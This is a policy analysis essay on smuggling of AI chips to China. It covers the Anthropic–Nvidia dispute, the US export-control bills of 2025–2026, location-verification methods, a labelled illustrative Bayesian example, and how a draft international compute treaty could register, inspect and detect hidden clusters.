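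However, neither case is good evidence about AI chips. Intel processors are not AI chips, and "display cards" could mean ordinary gaming hardware. Wccftech wrote, in *NVIDIA's chips have been smuggled to China through live lobsters*, that the incidents it had covered mostly involved consumer PC parts. People smuggle those for reasons such as avoiding import taxes. The incidents Anthropic cited did happen, but it was wrong to use them as examples of how smugglers got around controls on AI chips, unless it knew more about the cards than the press did.

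Nvidia's reply was no better. Nvidia called real incidents tall tales, and its point about size does not apply to the H100 plug-in card, which fits in a suitcase. It also responded to Anthropic's weakest examples but not to the more serious claim about hundreds of millions of dollars. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China during the same weeks that Nvidia and Anthropic were having this argument.

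Anthropic and Nvidia each described the other's motive fairly accurately. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and tighter export controls threatened Nvidia's sales. But knowing their motives would not have helped a reader find out what the shipments contained.

Politicians made the same kind of argument in November 2026, after reports of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Representative John Moolenaar called Jensen Huang "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls" and said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The reported affair is a good reason to re-examine what Jensen Huang told officials, but it can't show that he was wrong. For instance, whether Huawei would take over the customers Nvidia lost, as he said, depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

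### From claims to official action

Smuggling claims helped to build support for a whole set of measures, several of which have little to do with smuggling.

| Measure | Date | What it deals with | Does the case for it depend on smuggling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Legal sales of a slower chip | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Introduced April 2025 | Rewards for reporting export violations | Mostly |
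| Chip Security Act | Introduced May 2025 | The location of exported chips | Yes |
| Remote access rule | November 2026 | Chips rented abroad, and exports to five countries | Only for the five countries |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the defence bill, December 2026 | Future sales of the fastest chips, and renting | No |
| MATCH Act | Cleared for the defence bill, December 2026 | Machines for making chips | No |

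Nvidia disclosed the new licence requirement for the H20 on 15 April 2025, one day before the House Select Committee published its count of DeepSeek's chips, so that report cannot have caused the decision. In its filing, Nvidia wrote that the government was worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The claim that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s had been publicly debated since January and may have influenced officials. But when the administration reversed the decision in July, it argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which does not depend on how many chips had been smuggled.

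**Money for enforcement.** Allen told Congress that BIS had "grossly inadequate resources" and needed more staff, enforcement agents and better data analysis. As evidence he cited The Information's 2024 reporting, but he overstated it. He said journalists had interviewed people in eight distinct smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Liu interviewed eight smugglers but described only two deals of that size in the article. Allen also presented SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 10,000 H100s at DeepSeek as "at least" 10,000. BIS could use more inspectors even if the trade were a tenth of the size, so the case for hiring them does not depend on either exaggeration.

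The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. Insiders knew about the dummy servers in the Supermicro case long before the public did, so rewarding tips might produce better evidence than another count of online sellers. Rewards also give people a reason to exaggerate, but investigators can check a tip against records before they pay.

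The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, has been the main response to smuggling itself. When lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

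As drafted, the bill allows site inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. The signals are the strictest option. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply, which travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer if only that chip can produce the reply.

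But a chip can respond only when it is switched on. Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, and that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" at Megaspeed, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A missing reply could therefore mean that a chip is in storage or that it has been smuggled to China. Inspectors would still have to check in person, but they would know which chips to look for.

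Nvidia later announced, on 30 November 2026, that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

### November and December 2026

No estimate of total smuggling seems to have been decisive in advancing these bills. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who thought the news about Jensen Huang's affair made Congress more likely to act. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" for limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

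The administration acted first, with the remote access rule that BIS (2026) released on 15 November. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS said in the release that renting chips abroad could defeat the existing restrictions, but did not estimate how many Chinese companies were renting them.

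On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval leaders needed to add three of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it includes language against remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. Leaders had not published the final text as of 4 December.

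A year earlier Nvidia, with help from the White House, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Since then, the Supermicro charges and a guilty plea had made the evidence of smuggling much stronger, but politicians also had stronger reasons to be seen acting against Nvidia.

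### What happened to the uncertainty

The clearest case of Congress adopting an outside estimate is the House Select Committee's count of DeepSeek's chips, which came from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had published a rough central estimate without a range, and the true number could be higher or lower. The committee wrote "at least 60,000", which turned the estimate into a minimum.

Estimates of the whole trade come with ranges. A lawmaker using the CNAS estimate could have said that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, which is accurate but unpersuasive in a speech. Scott gave no number in his opening statement on 3 December 2026, transcribed by Hendrix. He referred to "troubling reports" and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Leaving out the number avoids false precision, but it also makes it impossible to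 tell whether a measure is worth its cost, because a tracking system for every exported chip is easier to justify against 600,000 smuggled chips than against 20,000.

### Beijing's position

The Chinese government has said very little about whether smuggled chips are in the country. Beijing's denial that Alice Huang is a spy does not address where Megaspeed's chips went. It generally argues that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. From that point of view, it has little to investigate, because selling the chips is legal in China.

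On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had security flaws or "backdoors". The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Beijing also wants companies to buy Chinese chips instead of H20s, so its concern about tracking may have been partly a pretext. But a government could reasonably object to foreign chips that report their location to Washington.

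### The case that the fears were exaggerated

The best version of this argument accepts that smuggling happens but disputes its importance. DeepSeek probably trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which it could buy legally in 2023, and may have rented the Blackwells used for V4. The clearest figure in a guilty plea for chips that reached China is 1,776 H100s, while the large totals depend on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Smuggled chips also arrive in scattered batches without Nvidia's support, so a lab may get less use out of them than one would expect from their number.

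China's behaviour adds to this case. If Reuters' figure is right, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not let them in. Together they have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China in two years, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. A country that depended on smuggled chips would presumably not leave them there. Even Allen, who wanted far more spending on enforcement, thought China's ability to make its own chips was the greater long-term challenge.

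The argument about H200s is weaker than it looks, because Beijing, not the labs, decides what may enter China. A lab that can't get a permit may be more willing to pay a smuggler. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for servers is also hard to explain if the low counts are right.

The point about proportion is harder to dismiss. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling was the smallest of China's four sources of AI computing power, slightly behind legal imports and about half as large as either domestic chips or remote access. Epoch AI's higher median would put smuggling ahead of legal imports but still behind the other two.

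## Weighing a new allegation, and what would change under an international limit on AI computing power

Readers usually first see an allegation about smuggled chips in a headline, months or years before a court or a researcher can test it. They can still judge roughly how credible it is.

1. Write down the exact claim: which chip, how many, where and when, and whether someone smuggled the chips, rented them or trained a model on them. "The lab uses banned chips" could mean any of these.
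2. Find the first source. Follow each article back to a person who could have seen the chips, an invoice or a shipping record. If the trail ends at "reportedly", the claim is still a rumour.
3. Count independent sources, not articles. Two reporters who spoke to the same official have one source between them, and so do two officials who read the same intelligence report.
4. Ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Megaspeed's near-empty office looked suspicious, but an honest cloud company could have one too.
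5. Decide in advance what finding would change the verdict. Anyone who believes that a lab trained on smuggled chips should be able to name a document that would persuade them otherwise.

### An invented allegation

Bayes' rule puts the fourth step into numbers. It works with odds, so a 20% chance becomes 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

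Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and the odds stay the same.

Osprey, an invented lab in Hangzhou, is accused of training its newest model inside China on smuggled Blackwell chips. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A reader starts by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true, guessing that about one in five labs of Osprey's size has done this.

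An unnamed US official then tells a newspaper that the claim is true. The reader estimates a 30% chance of such a statement if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, because officials can misread intelligence or have a policy to promote. The statement is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%.

A second newspaper quotes the same official. It would probably have done so whether or not the official was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

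Next, customs records show that Osprey's main supplier, a Malaysian company, imported 2,000 more Blackwell chips than inspectors found at its sites. The reader estimates a 60% chance of such a gap if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, because the missing chips could be in a warehouse.

Finally, a researcher finds the hardware fingerprint of a Blackwell chip in the model's weights. The reader puts the chance of this finding at 80% if the claim is true, because the method doesn't work on every model, and at 40% if it is false, because Osprey could have rented Blackwells abroad.

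| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim | Probability if the second article counts as a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% | 20% |
| Official's statement | 3 | 43% | 43% |
| Second article, same official | 1 (wrongly 3) | 43% | 69% |
| Gap in shipping records | 2 | 60% | 82% |
| Blackwell fingerprint | 2 | 75% | 90% |

Counting the official twice raises the reader's confidence from 75% to 90%. Counting the same quotation again in a third newspaper would raise it to 96%, although nobody would have learned anything new.

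The fingerprint gets a ratio of only 2 because a rented Blackwell leaves the same pattern as a smuggled one. For the simpler claim that Osprey used Blackwells at all, the ratio could be in the hundreds, since Unemployment Labs reported matches that chance can't explain.

The ratio also depends on how common renting is. If only 10% of labs without smuggled Blackwells had rented some and left a readable fingerprint, the ratio would be 8 and the final probability 92%. The remote access rule of November 2026 could lower that share by making renting harder. A Blackwell fingerprint in a new Chinese model would then be stronger evidence of smuggling, unless labs learn to hide the fingerprint.

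Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If the official had relied on the same customs records, the gap would add almost nothing, and the final figure would be about 60%. The result also depends on the starting probability, so a sceptic who began at 5% would reach only 39% on the same evidence.

Suppose a contract then turns up for a Malaysian cluster of the right size, covering the right dates. If such a contract is ten times as likely to turn up when the claim is false as when it is true, the probability that the claim is true falls from 75% to 23%. The reader who counted the official twice would still be at 47%.

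### From export rules to a treaty

China never promised to obey US export rules. A smuggler who takes chips to Shenzhen breaks American law, but the Chinese government breaks no treaty by letting the chips in. It has no duty to look for them, report them or admit inspectors. The US government makes the accusation, judges the evidence and chooses the penalty.

Under an international agreement to limit computing power, China would have made a promise that others could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Any group of connected or co-located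 chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that is open to monitoring.

Countries would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, listing their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that failed, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours.

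Compliance with the treaty would depend on whether a chip was in a declared site, regardless of how it had entered the country. Even a lawfully bought chip would violate the treaty if it were in a secret cluster. Owners of smuggled chips might still be afraid to register them, because the draft gives both governments everything in the register, and American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to find the suppliers. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty to get an accurate count.

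Under an international limit, investigators could often learn more from the same evidence. If a country had declared no Blackwells and no use of them abroad, a Blackwell fingerprint would suggest that its declaration was incomplete. The draft also requires countries to hand over copies of larger models on request, so inspectors could search unpublished weights for fingerprints.

However, the Council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. The draft also lets a country take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that another is breaking the rules to develop superintelligence. It calls these a last resort, but its definitions do not say what makes evidence credible. A government that counted one official as two sources could therefore launch an attack on weaker evidence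 than it realized. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a related objection to a different proposal, arguing that even with good monitoring technology, countries would have to trust the first declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the body that settles disputes.

### The proposed limits beside the smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is about 18,000 to 100,000 times the 16-chip threshold.

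Other proposals allow more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in several of them, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Those two state their limits in operations per second. Dividing by 989 trillion, the number of 16-bit operations an H100 can perform each second, converts them to H100-equivalents.

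| Proposal | What it would do | Threshold in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's range as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Require monitoring | 16 | 18,000 to 100,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Require a licence | about 100 | 2,900 to 16,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Require a licence | about 1,000 | 290 to 1,600 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prohibit | about 10,000 | 29 to 160 |
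| *Keep the Future Human* | Prohibit | about 100,000 | 3 to 16 |

Even the low end of the estimate is about three times the most generous threshold. But the thresholds are meant for chips working together, while Epoch AI counts chips that may be spread among hundreds of buyers, so the estimate does not mean that China has a secret cluster of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns, however, that better methods of distributed training could make small clusters useful for large training runs when combined, which would make this distinction less reassuring.

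### False accusations and missed violations

Suppose a treaty instead capped China's total at 2 million H100-equivalents, an invented figure. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.1 million from legal imports and domestic makers. If that number were exact, China would exceed the cap only if it also had more than 900,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If we fit a lognormal curve, a common choice for lopsided estimates, to Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, the chance of this is a little under 30%.

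If a government accused China on this evidence, it would be wrong about seven times in ten, but if it said nothing, it would miss a real violation the other three.

Demanding stronger proof makes false accusations less likely but missed violations more likely. If the accuser wanted to be 95% sure of a violation, and its estimates were as uncertain as Epoch AI's, it would have to wait until its central estimate of smuggled chips passed 2 million. China could have 1.5 million, 600,000 over the cap, and would probably not be accused.

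A declaration would be hard to judge for the same reason. If China declared 400,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, the figure would fall within Epoch AI's range and might be complete. If it were complete, an accuser relying on the median of 660,000 would demand 260,000 that did not exist. If the true number were 1.5 million, the same declaration would omit 1.1 million, enough for 110 clusters of 10,000.

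### Registers and random checks

New chips would be easier to track than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three make the fast memory, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates the final packaging. Inspectors could record chips at these few places and follow them to a declared site. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It expects to find 98.5% of existing chips under its proposed US–China deal, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would still leave about 300,000 chips missing.

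A register helps only if its entries are true. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks on export documents as having low effectiveness, because smugglers can forge papers and use shell companies to hide their role. They suggest backing up a register by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Under a treaty, an international body could collect the chips instead.

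Even a few random requests would be effective. If the 50,000 unexplained chips among Megaspeed's 136,000 imports had really been missing, ten requests would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

They could also provide the random audit that estimates of total smuggling lack. Suppose smugglers had taken 3% of all chips, in line with Epoch AI's median, and officials requested 2,000 chips at random. About 60 would fail to arrive, giving a 90% range of roughly 2.4% to 3.6% for the smuggled share. Out of a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents, that is 520,000 to 800,000, a much narrower range than Epoch AI's.

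This calculation treats all chips as equally fast and every missing chip as smuggled. In practice, some missing chips would be broken, lost or in a warehouse, and some owners would refuse. Cheats could put a requested serial number on another chip or send a replica. The register would have to include chips resold from one foreign country to another, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would cooperate.

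### Location checks

CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add software that would let owners prove their chips were not in China, partly because the results would show how much smuggling there was. One method times a chip's replies to trusted servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software for this method would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. These sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's profits.

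Besides leaving chips switched off, owners can interfere with the timing. If the system assumes ordinary internet delays, a fast private line can make a chip look closer than it is, though not closer than the speed of the signal allows. An attacker who took over one of the servers could fake the measurements entirely.

False alarms would be a particular problem for a treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several unsolved questions, including how accurate the method can be near countries under export controls and how to keep false alarms rare. If a system checked 5 million chips and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would report 5,000 correctly located chips as being in the wrong place, more than 300 times the 16-chip threshold. Inspectors would need a second check before anyone made an accusation.

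### Inspections and hidden sites

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but so expensive that they should be saved for risky cases. Citing the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case as a warning, they say inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines work. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the secret key inside it, because copying a sticker wouldn't be enough to pass. Video inspections are cheaper, but a cheat might replace the live feed with AI-generated video.

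None of this finds an undeclared site. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where early inspections focused on known facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. They now use much broader information about a country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar methods for AI, such as asking suppliers of specialised data centre equipment where they delivered it, and checking building designs for hidden rooms.

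Satellites can help detect large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. They conclude that sites that aren't hidden are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a country trying to hide its chips could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

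Scher and colleagues also think that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are probably fairly easy to find, but they expect their own threshold of 16 to be difficult to enforce. They would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the Council changes the limit. If China hid 290,000 H100-equivalents in sites of 10,000, inspectors would need more than a year to visit all 29 sites, even if they knew every address.

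More inspections would narrow the range, but governments may not accept them. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each extra check can expose valuable secrets, while limits on what inspectors may see leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. An estimate as wide as Epoch AI's would help those opponents, since anyone who distrusted China could cite its upper figure of 1.6 million.
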